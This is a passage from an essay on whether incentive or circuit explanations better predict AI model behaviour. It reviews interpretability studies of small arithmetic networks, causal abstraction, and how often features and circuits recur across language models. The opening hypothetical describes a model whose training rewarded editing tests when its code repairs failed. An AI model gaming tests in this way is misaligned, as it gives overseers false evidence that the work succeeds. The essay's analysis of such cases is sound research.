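The most serious objection to pluralism is that it doesn't address the cases where the dispute matters, in which the two explanations give conflicting answers to the same question. Suppose a company gives the model from run B a task whose error message points to a line in the program. Someone who knows only the incentive might predict that the model will edit the tests, because that earned reward, while someone who knows the circuit will predict that it will rewrite the line.

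Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon make a related criticism of van Fraassen. They argue that if context alone decides which factors are relevant, then anything can explain anything, and the positions of the planets could explain the time of a person's death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* distinguishes the harmless claim that our interests determine which question we ask from the troubling claim that they also determine whether an answer to a fully specified question is correct. Pluralists about AI models need only the harmless claim. They can agree that once someone asks what run B will do on this task, facts about run B determine the correct answer.

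They can also reply that the training incentive doesn't by itself predict that run B will edit the tests. The incentive is a matter of which outputs scored well on the training tasks, so it covers this new task only if training included similar ones. The prediction also requires assuming that training gave the model a general tendency to edit tests whenever its repairs fail. That assumption is about the finished model, and it is false in run B. The disagreement is then between two hypotheses about what the model learned, and a researcher can settle it by giving the model the task. The reward still explains why so many models with this training tamper with tests.

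People usually cite incentives to predict how a model will behave in new situations, but accepting this reply means accepting that incentives can't do this without an assumption about how the training generalizes. When nobody has traced a model's circuit, the incentive and the behavior of similar models may still be the best guide available. But if researchers have traced that model's circuit and tested their account on similar inputs, the account's prediction should take precedence.

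## Whether one task produces one algorithm in small networks

Step 2 of the argument for incentive explanations is that mechanisms differ from model to model. This is hard to test on large models because nobody can read all of their circuits. It is easier to test on small networks that learn arithmetic. They have only a few layers, and mathematicians understand the task completely, so researchers can write down a formula for what a whole network computes and compare it with the network's outputs.

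Most of this research is about modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so that 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and gives every possible answer c a score called a logit. Training pushes the logit of the correct answer above the others. This incentive is the same in nearly all the experiments, so any differences between the resulting algorithms must have another cause.

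### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered small transformers that had learned to add modulo 113. Their networks turn addition into rotation, and later researchers named the algorithm Clock. It places each number t on a circle at the angle wt, where w = 2πk/p. Here p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. An ordinary clock face has p = 12 and k = 1, which puts neighboring numbers 30 degrees apart. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, and it adds two angles by multiplying these values:

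cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

A similar identity gives the sine. The logit for an answer c is then

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c = a + b. One frequency is rarely enough in practice. With p = 113 and k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct one. At k = 50 the same wrong answer scores −0.94. The network therefore runs the algorithm at several frequencies in parallel and adds up the logits.

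These networks also exhibit grokking, meaning that they memorize the training pairs early but start to get unseen pairs right only much later. Nanda and colleagues found that the Clock circuit forms gradually while the network still has its memorized answers, which training later removes. Memorization and the Clock circuit both give the right outputs on the training pairs, so the incentive alone hardly distinguishes them. Researchers usually add weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, because it encourages the general solution. But weight decay penalizes weights rather than outputs, so it isn't part of the training incentive. One incentive can therefore support two mechanisms within a single run, although they behave alike only on the training pairs.

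### Two accounts of how networks combine permutations

Chughtai and colleagues asked whether Clock was an instance of something more general. Modular addition is a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The ways to reorder five objects form another group, with 120 elements. In that group, the result of combining two reorderings can depend on which comes first.

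Their proposed algorithm uses representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each answer c the logit

tr(ρ(a) · ρ(b) · ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the right answer. In modular addition the matrices are rotations of a plane, and the trace works out to 2cos(w(a + b − c)). Clock is therefore a special case, and each frequency is a different representation.

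In a network that had learned to combine permutations of five objects, two representations accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in the logits. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only that part of the logits, the network's loss on test pairs fell by 70 percent. Every network they studied seemed to use the same algorithm, but the number of representations, which ones formed and in what order varied with the seed and the training settings. Because of this variation, they argued for weak universality and against the strong form.

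*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the pattern. It proves that in two-layer networks trained on every possible pair, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation, meaning one that doesn't break down into smaller ones. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, from earlier the same year, had established the corresponding result for modular addition. For groups where order doesn't matter, He and colleagues also showed that a neuron keeps whichever representation leads at initialization, while the others shrink exponentially. The task and architecture therefore explain why neurons specialize, but which representation each one learns depends on the random starting weights. The proof assumes that neurons square their inputs, which makes the mathematics tractable but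 isn't what most networks do. It also can't address grokking, because no pairs are held out of training.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated Chughtai and colleagues' experiment on permutations of five and six objects and found a different algorithm. The algorithm uses cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. For addition modulo 6, the subgroup {0, 3} gives the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. For permutations, one coset contains every reordering that moves the object in place 5 to place 1.

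One of their neurons tests whether the combined permutation belongs to that coset. Suppose the earlier permutation moves the object in place 5 to place j. The combined permutation belongs to the coset only if the later one then moves that object from place j to place 1. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places. It takes the value of the place from which the later permutation fills place 1 and subtracts the value of place j. If the two places are the same, the result is zero. If the earlier permutation moves the object to place 4 and the later one fills place 1 from place 2, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4. The neuron then fires, and the network can rule out every answer in the coset. The neuron does not fire when the result is negative, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify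 any permutation of five objects.

Stander and colleagues used the same architecture and task as Chughtai and colleagues, and argued that the earlier account of such networks was wrong, not that their own networks solved the task in a new way. Counting published algorithms would therefore give two mechanisms where there may be only one. Stander and colleagues concluded from the dispute that even in so simple a setting, it is very hard to be confident in an interpretation.

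### The Pizza algorithm

Modular addition itself provided a clearer case of two mechanisms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, using 80 percent of the 3,481 possible pairs for training. One network had ordinary attention, which can multiply information about the two inputs, and it learned the Clock algorithm. In another, they fixed the attention to weight both inputs equally, which removes this way of multiplying. That network also reached perfect accuracy, but with an algorithm they called Pizza.

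Pizza starts from the same circle. Instead of adding the two angles, it averages the two positions, which gives a point somewhere inside the circle. The direction of this midpoint indicates the sum. The network reads the direction using absolute values, which are easy to build from standard neurons. The logit is

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the center of the circle, which depends on how far apart a and b are. The second factor is the Clock logit.

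Three pairs that add up to 8 modulo 12 show how Pizza and Clock differ at the lowest frequency, where w is 30 degrees. The distance factor is |cos(30°)|, or about 0.87, for 3 and 5, and 0.5 for 2 and 6. For 1 and 7 it is |cos(90°)| = 0, because the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle and their midpoint is the center. Pizza then gives all twelve answers a score of zero, so the scores don't distinguish the correct answer from the others. Clock gives 8 a score of 1 for all three pairs, and the next-highest answers, 7 and 9, score about 0.87.

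With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on the circle, but some pairs come close. For 0 and 29, the factor is only 0.03 at the lowest frequency but nearly 1 at twice that frequency, where the two numbers are almost side by side. A Pizza network can therefore use other circles to compensate for pairs that one circle handles poorly.

To test this account, Zhong and colleagues removed circles from the trained networks' embeddings, the lists of numbers that encode the inputs. With only one circle left, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and it failed completely at particular distances between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles it scored 91.4 percent, while the Clock network scored 100 percent. For each isolated circle in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the logits, compared with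 75 percent for the Clock formula.

They then varied the attention gradually. If M is the network's own table of attention weights and J is a table of ones, they used

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

so that α = 0 fixes the attention and α = 1 leaves it alone. Among networks with circular embeddings, Pizza dominated at low α and Clock at high α, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks the boundary was at a higher α, perhaps because extra width strengthens the other layers more than it strengthens attention. The boundary wasn't absolute. In a very wide network with ordinary attention, they obtained a Pizza solution after several tries.

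The attention setting and the width are part of the architecture, so one training incentive led to the same behavior through different algorithms, as step 2 requires. The experiment provides little evidence about step 1, because Zhong and colleagues discarded the runs that didn't reach perfect accuracy on held-out pairs. The remaining networks behave alike partly because they were selected for it. Some networks also used algorithms other than Clock and Pizza. Only about a third of the successful one-layer networks and 6 to 12 percent of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in clean circles. Some of the rest used lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later study.

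### Approximate cosets

By 2023, the small-network evidence seemed to favor step 2. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that the apparently different solutions are versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to the theorem, a number's remainders when divided by smaller numbers with no common factor can identify it. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each list is a coset, and the two cosets intersect only at 10.

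The theorem works for 91 because 91 = 7 × 13. It doesn't help with a prime like 59, yet networks easily learn to add modulo 59. McCracken and colleagues therefore relaxed the idea of a coset. Suppose a neuron's activity follows a cosine wave of frequency 11. With modulus 66, the wave repeats every 6 numbers, so the neuron responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and 18, which belong to one exact coset. With modulus 67, the frequency doesn't divide the modulus, and the neuron's responses to these numbers decline slightly, from 1 to 0.996, 0.982 and 0.961. McCracken and colleagues call a set of inputs that produce nearly equal responses in this way an approximate coset. In their algorithm, neurons at each frequency pick out approximate cosets that contain the answer, and adding the logits across frequencies identifies the number where they overlap.

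Surprisingly few frequencies are enough. Suppose that at a random frequency, a given wrong answer has one chance in four of scoring close to the right one. The chance that it does so at all of m frequencies is (1/4)ᵐ. With n − 1 wrong answers, we expect about n/4ᵐ of them to survive, which falls below 1 once m is greater than log₄ n. The required number of frequencies therefore grows with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues proved a precise version for random frequencies. For a probability of at least ρ that the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a share δ of the maximum score, it is enough that

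m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, this gives 5 frequencies for a modulus of 59 and 9 for a modulus of 5,900. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically with the modulus, including in networks with the attention settings associated with Clock and with Pizza.

The number of frequencies a network learns still depends on its architecture. One-layer networks without trainable embeddings learn every available frequency, about n/2 of them. Adding either another layer or trainable embeddings reduces the number to a handful, though McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

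McCracken and colleagues compare their unifying algorithm to a general search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, so they accept that the networks differ in detail. They also note in their proof that any neuron whose activity follows a wave will respond to an approximate coset, so the informative part is the evidence that neurons do follow such waves. When they replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, over a wide range of training settings, the networks generally kept their accuracy. This result wasn't inevitable, because *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealized networks built from square waves, or from a mixture of square and cosine waves, also reach perfect accuracy as they get wider.

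The connection to permutations is more tentative. Stander and colleagues found exact cosets in networks trained on permutations, and exact cosets are a special case of approximate ones. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group, but they note that they haven't tested the many groups between the cyclic groups of modular addition and the full permutation groups.

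In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further, arguing that networks with ordinary attention do not learn Clock at all. They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and studied the shape each group's combined inputs trace out over all pairs of numbers. Under both attention settings the shape was a flat disc, which is what averaging two points on a circle produces. They also found a disc in two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of Clock and Pizza. In a network that received its two inputs side by side, the shape was a torus, the surface of a doughnut, but a simple projection flattens it into the disc. They concluded that Clock and Pizza no longer count against universality.

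Their own measurements leave room for disagreement. They compared the distributions of various properties across hundreds of networks, using a score that is near zero when two distributions match. Between the two attention settings, the score was only 0.03 for the number pairs that activate neurons most strongly, but 0.78 for gradient symmetry, which measures whether small changes to the two inputs affect the logits in the same way. Zhong and colleagues had used gradient symmetry as one way to distinguish the algorithms, and in the original pair of networks it was 99 percent for Pizza and 33 percent for Clock. So the first layers have nearly the same geometry, but the networks as a whole still tend to respond differently to small changes in their inputs.

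### What "the same algorithm" means

The theory of causal abstraction offers a way to state the disagreement exactly. It treats an algorithm as a set of variables and rules, and asks whether a network's internal states follow those rules when researchers change them. Let h be some of the network's activations, and let τ be a translation that turns activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Write N for the network's next stage of computation and A for the algorithm's. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

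τ(N(h)) = A(τ(h))

for the states the network reaches by itself and also for those that researchers impose. In other words, computing and then translating gives the same result as translating and then computing.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, describe the usual test. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy the activations that supposedly encode one of the algorithm's variables from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

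The pairs (14, 15) and (0, 29) both add up to 29 modulo 59. According to Clock, the internal variable at each frequency depends only on the sum, so copying it from the run on one pair to the run on the other should change nothing. This holds in a network that follows the Clock formula. In a network that follows the Pizza formula, copying the lowest-frequency variable from the run on (0, 29) into the run on (14, 15) cuts that frequency's score for 29 from nearly 1 to 0.03, so Clock is not an abstraction of that network.

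A coarser algorithm has a single internal variable, the sum, which stands for the values at all frequencies together, and it outputs only the final answer. If we copy all the values at once, both networks still answer 29, because each gets both pairs right. If we copy them from a pair that adds up to 40, both answer 40. At this level of detail, the two networks run the same algorithm.

We can therefore say that two networks run the same algorithm at a given grain if one algorithm described at that grain is an abstraction of both. Each network may need its own translation τ, so different neurons can implement the shared algorithm in each network. The chosen variables and interventions fix the grain, which makes the earlier point about grain testable.

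An algorithm can also be too coarse to be interesting. A table that lists the answer to every sum, with no internal variables, is an abstraction of every accurate network, but it only restates the behavior they share. The account by McCracken and colleagues is finer than this table but coarser than the Clock and Pizza formulas. Unlike the table, it predicts wavelike neurons and a logarithmic number of frequencies, but it doesn't predict which network will lose accuracy when researchers remove circles. That omission matters for compressing a network by deleting parts of it, but not for predicting its answer to 14 + 15.

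### One network with thousands of explanations

All these comparisons assume that each network has one mechanism to find. Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption on networks small enough to check every possibility. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. These algorithms have different intermediate steps, and we would expect a trained network to use one of them.

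Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits by testing every subset of the network's parts with everything else deleted. They found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical operations consistent with their activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the other direction, from two candidate algorithms, and searched for places in the network that matched them under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible, since they attribute different steps to the network or place the same steps in different neurons.

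As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation when the search started from circuits. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity for each.

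This undermines the simplest test of step 2, which is to explain two models separately and see whether the explanations differ. Suppose two networks each have 1,000 valid explanations, 200 of which apply to both. If researchers pick one explanation for each network at random, the two will match only about twice in 10,000 attempts, so they would almost always report different mechanisms despite the shared explanations. To support step 2, researchers need to show that no explanation at the chosen grain fits both networks.

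Universality is also harder to establish when each network has thousands of valid explanations, because finding one that fits two networks is weak evidence that they work alike. A shared explanation is stronger evidence if it passes tests that most of the alternatives fail.

Larger models may not allow so many valid explanations. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the added noise, so it is easy for an explanation to match the network's behavior. The modulo 59 task has 3,481 input pairs, and an explanation has to get all of them right. The circuit search also accepted any part of the network that worked by itself, even if other parts contributed to the output. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a fuller version of causal abstraction, in which an explanation must account for the parts it leaves out, could reduce the number of valid explanations. They did find 3,209 valid circuits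 in part of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. But that part had only ten neurons, so the result is better evidence that the problem persists with realistic data than that it persists at larger scales.

One could also accept several explanations, as long as each predicts the network's behavior and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues consider this a reasonable position, but it leaves open how many mechanisms there are, and the argument from coverage depends on the answer. The lack of a unique circuit also doesn't automatically favor incentive explanations, since several rewards can fit one behavior too.

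*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. It found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in how researchers search for and judge a circuit, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. If two proposed circuits function differently, an intervention for which they predict different results can show which one describes the model better.

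## Whether features and circuits recur across language models

Language models are too complicated to compare as wholes, so researchers compare their parts, such as attention heads, neurons, features or small circuits. The results depend on what differs between the models (random seed, size, family or architecture) and on the rule for deciding whether two parts match.

### What can match between two models

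Induction heads are among the best-known parts of language models. Suppose "Marla Quint" appears in a text, and "Marla" appears again later. One attention head attends from each word to the word before it, so the model's activations at "Quint" record that "Marla" came just before. In a later layer, the induction head uses that record to attend from the second "Marla" to "Quint", and makes "Quint" more probable as the next word. Together the two heads form an induction circuit.

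Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which a part of one model can correspond to a part of another:

- Function: both parts do the same job.
- Position: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Development: they form at the same point in training.
- Relations: they connect to the same kinds of other parts.
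- Configuration: their weights or activations have a similar geometry.

Trott requires two parts to share a function before calling them the same, and takes the other matches as further evidence. Induction heads in different models tend to match in the first four ways. A head's number within its layer doesn't count as a position, because the order of heads in a layer is arbitrary.

Language models can develop similar attention heads at about the same point in training but in different layers. Trott examined heads that attend to the previous word in Pythia, a family of open language models, using nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Trott recorded the strongest previous-word attention in each model at 16 points in training. This attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, at every size. A single curve that depended only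 on the training step accounted for 95 percent of the variation across all the models, although larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher peaks. The location of the heads was less consistent. In the smallest models, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Trott measured where the heads attend but not what they contribute to predictions, so it is partly an assumption that they serve the same function.

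### Attention heads across seeds

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison of seeds. They trained GPT-style models from scratch in 26 configurations, with 50 seeds for each configuration of 2, 4 or 8 layers and 5 seeds for each configuration of 12 layers. The largest models had 124 million weights.

To compare attention heads from two models, Bali and colleagues gave both models the same prompts. For each prompt, a head produces a table of how strongly every token attends to every earlier one. They computed the cosine similarity of the two heads' tables, which is 1 when the tables are proportional, and averaged it over the prompts. They then matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of the other model. A head's stability is its average best-match score over all the models trained from other seeds.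 If its best matches in three other models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, its stability is 0.7.

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose near the end. The dip was larger in deeper models and with longer prompts. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly.

A score of 0.70 does not mean that the heads are 70 percent the same, because attention weights are never negative and so even two unrelated heads usually score above zero. Choosing the best of eight candidates raises the score further. Part of the dip may occur because heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbors, which gives each one many possible partners in another model, while middle-layer heads are more distinctive.

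The variation would matter less if only unimportant heads varied. Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Unstable heads tended to be more important in later layers than in earlier ones, although the correlations were small and noisy.

Replacing the Adam optimizer with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the rest of the update, made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feedforward layers. The models predicted text about equally well with either optimizer. Since the optimizer is not part of the training incentive, the incentive alone doesn't determine how much mechanisms vary between seeds. With the same data and objective but different optimizers, one developer could find that step 2 holds for a circuit while another finds that it mostly doesn't.

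The residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, was consistently more stable than the heads that write to it. This may explain how models with different heads can produce similar outputs. But Bali and colleagues measured the stream with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how well the similarities between inputs in one model match those in the other, and ignores any rotation of the activations. This test is less strict than comparing attention tables entry by entry, so some of the difference in stability may come from the choice of measure.

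### Universal neurons

Few individual neurons recur. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, ran 5 million tokens through five copies of GPT-2 Small trained from different seeds. For each neuron, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in another copy. They then subtracted a baseline for accidental matches, which was the neuron's best correlation with a randomly rotated version of the other copy's layer. They called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5.

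By this definition, 5.7 percent of neurons were universal at the last point they examined, three quarters of the way through training. The share was 11.3 percent with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4 percent with a threshold of 0.6. Yet turning off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions far more than turning off the others, especially in the first layer. More than 80 percent of the neurons that were universal at one point remained so at the next.

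The models may still represent the same things despite the low share. One model can spread a feature over hundreds of neurons, and another model can use a different combination of neurons for the same feature. Researchers therefore need a way to extract features from the neurons before they can compare them.

### Why features are hard to count

The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. Its first half, the encoder, calculates how active each candidate feature is:

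fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the list of activations, and wᵢ and bᵢ are numbers the autoencoder learns. The second half, the decoder, gives each feature a direction dᵢ and rebuilds the activations as the sum of fᵢ(x) · dᵢ over all the features. In the basic version, training minimizes

(rebuilding error)² + λ · Σ fᵢ(x)

The second term penalizes activity, so only a few features are active on any input. The candidate features usually far outnumber the neurons, and many of these features respond to something people recognize, such as percent signs or words for frequency.

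If researchers train an autoencoder on each of two models and find different features, the models may differ, or the autoencoders may have divided similar activations differently because they had different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, isolated the second possibility by training two autoencoders on the same layer of one Pythia model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same data in the same order, with only their seeds differing. They paired the features one to one to maximize average similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a pair as shared if it appeared in both pairings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

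Two autoencoders trained on the same model shared only 42 percent of their features. Larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Among nine autoencoders trained on the same Pythia layer, about 35 percent of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features were interpretable, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So a 42 percent overlap between autoencoders for two models does not show that the models differ.

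The share falls as autoencoders get larger and rises with longer training. It is also higher for autoencoders that use the penalty above than for those that keep only a fixed number of the most active features. Earlier researchers reported that over 90 percent of features matched across seeds, but they used smaller autoencoders with the penalty.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. Unstable features mostly respond to rare surface patterns and have little effect individually, but as a group they can describe a space that other autoencoders also find. For example, two autoencoders can each fully describe the same three-dimensional space using three perpendicular directions. If one set is rotated relative to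 the other, every cosine similarity between them can be 2/3 or lower, so a similarity threshold of 0.7 would count all six features as unshared.

There may still be a common list of features that every autoencoder partly recovers. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that if such a list exists, under certain conditions larger autoencoders recover more of it, starting with the most common features. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70 percent of the features in 4,096-feature autoencoders had a match in all five larger autoencoders, which had up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features. Principal component analysis, an older way of finding important directions, gave at most 15 percent.

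This is more encouraging than the results on seeds, and the two are compatible if the unstable features are mostly rare ones. But Peng and colleagues compared autoencoders applied to the same model, so their results don't show that different models share features. They do suggest that autoencoders are more reliable than they seemed, and showing that models share features requires a reliable tool.

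### Features that match after a rotation

A rotation can also hide a match between two models. Suppose one model represents "French" along the first axis of its activations and "formal" along the second, while another represents "French" along the second axis and "formal" in the negative direction along the first. The features are perpendicular in both models, and a quarter turn converts one arrangement into the other.

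*Polymorphism Is Rotation* tested this idea on nine seeds of a Pythia model with 70 million weights. An autoencoder trained on the first seed failed on the others, and in most layers its reconstructions were worse than guessing the average activation every time. The test then used one batch of text to find the rotation R that brings another seed's activations, Aₙ, as close as possible to those of the first, A₁, by minimizing

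‖AₙR − A₁‖

After this rotation, the first seed's autoencoder explained 85 to 99 percent of the variation in the other seeds' activations. The rotations looked random. Engineers who wanted to use run A's test-file direction in a model from another seed would therefore have to rotate it first.

The reconstruction result may show only that the two models' activations have a similar overall shape. In a much smaller model from the same experiments, the autoencoder also explained 94 to 98 percent of the variation in random noise with the same averages and correlations as real activations. A better test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. The average correlation between a feature's activations in the two models was below 0.08 in every layer before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 afterward. Retraining the autoencoder can't explain why the correlation remained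 well below 1, because the experiment used the same autoencoder for both models. Rotation accounts for part of the difference between seeds, but this evidence doesn't show that it accounts for all of it.

Another of its results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. When each seed had its own autoencoder, the features' decoder directions matched closely without any rotation, with an average similarity above 0.9 in most layers. If the models' spaces are randomly rotated relative to one another, these directions should be unrelated. They may have matched because the autoencoders started from the same random directions and stayed close to them. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a large public collection from Google DeepMind, had started from the same seed, and suspect that an earlier report of matching features depended on this.

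### Transformers and Mamba

Comparing models with different architectures is a stronger test of universality. Mamba models don't have attention heads. They keep a state, a list of numbers that they update at each token and that has to hold any earlier information they use later. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared a Mamba model with a Pythia transformer of similar size in *Towards Universality*. They trained autoencoders on every layer of both models and ran a million tokens through them. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity had the highest correlation with it.

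They also made two comparisons that show how much of the mismatch comes from the architecture:

| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| A Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| A Mamba model | 0.681 |

Retraining only the autoencoders lowers the average from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Retraining the transformer with a new seed as well lowers it by another 0.081, and switching to Mamba lowers it by a further 0.044. Random features with similar sparsity averaged below 0.2. By this measure, changing the architecture matters less than changing the transformer's seed, which matters less than the randomness in training the autoencoders. The effect of architecture may be somewhat larger than 0.044, because the Mamba model has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates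 to match in Mamba as in another Pythia model.

Simple features matched best. More than a quarter of the Pythia features had a correlation above 0.95 with some Mamba feature, and most of the closest matches responded to a single token or punctuation mark. Pairs of features for more abstract themes had lower correlations, even when both seemed to represent the same theme, because the two might respond more strongly to different examples. Matching features also tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's layer 5 usually matched one near Mamba's layer 10.

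Wang and colleagues then looked for an induction circuit in Mamba. They replaced the activations along one route at a time with activations from an altered text, and measured how much each replacement reduced the model's probability of repeating the earlier word. For "Marla Quint", Mamba combines the two words through a convolution, an operation that mixes each token with the few before it. It stores the result in its layer 17 state and uses that state when "Marla" appears again. The transformer does something similar with two attention heads.

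Both models store a word together with the one before it and look it up later, so at a coarse grain they run the same algorithm. At a finer grain their algorithms differ, as well as their components, because Mamba stores the information one token late, at the word after "Quint". Wang and colleagues don't know why. They compared the circuits by hand, without calculating a similarity score, so this result is harder to assess than the one for features. It is still among the best evidence against step 2, because two very different architectures trained on the same objective developed similar circuits.

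### Model sizes and families

Comparisons of larger models usually use models that companies have already released. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of models such as Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They paired features that were active on the same tokens, then tested whether the paired features had similar geometric relations to one another in both models. Similarity in the middle layers was high compared with random pairings. But they discarded features that mainly responded to things like punctuation and spaces, and kept only pairs whose features shared at least one of the words that activated them most, so the result applies to a selection of well-matched features. Their main comparisons were also all between models from the same family.

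*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found differences between model families in how models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights decide which of two numbers is larger. Qwen models of different sizes shared a consistent circuit, in which a few attention heads write the relevant signal. In models from other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. These differences exist even at a fairly coarse grain, so they support step 2 better than a change in which neurons a model uses would.

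It doesn't show that one training incentive led to different circuits, though. Model families differ in data, architecture and optimizer settings at once, so the Qwen models may share a circuit because they had similar training. The argument from coverage needs models with the same incentive and different mechanisms, and released models from different companies rarely provide this.

Other researchers compare circuits by counting shared connections. A common score divides the number of connections that appear in both circuits by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 60, the score is 60/140, or about 0.43. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.74 between Llama models with 7 billion and 70 billion weights on factual questions, and 0.49 between GPT-2 and Llama. Both scores were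 higher on modular arithmetic, at 0.82 and 0.68.

Circuits also vary within a single model, so a score of 0.49 is not necessarily low. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average scores between 0.30 and 0.66 for circuits for different variants of the same task in the same model, counting only each circuit's strongest connections. The methods differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. But researchers who find a low score between two models should check whether rewording the task produces a similarly low score within one model.

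Models can also organize a computation similarly when their individual parts have no obvious counterparts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* compared small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on the same seven chains of linked facts. In each model, altering 12 selected neurons changed the answer for six of the seven chains, while altering 12 random neurons changed none. Altering the selected neurons had nearly the same effect when the question was reworded and almost no effect on the other chains. So all three families used small, specific groups of neurons, though the groups may have worked differently.

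### Backup circuits in a single model

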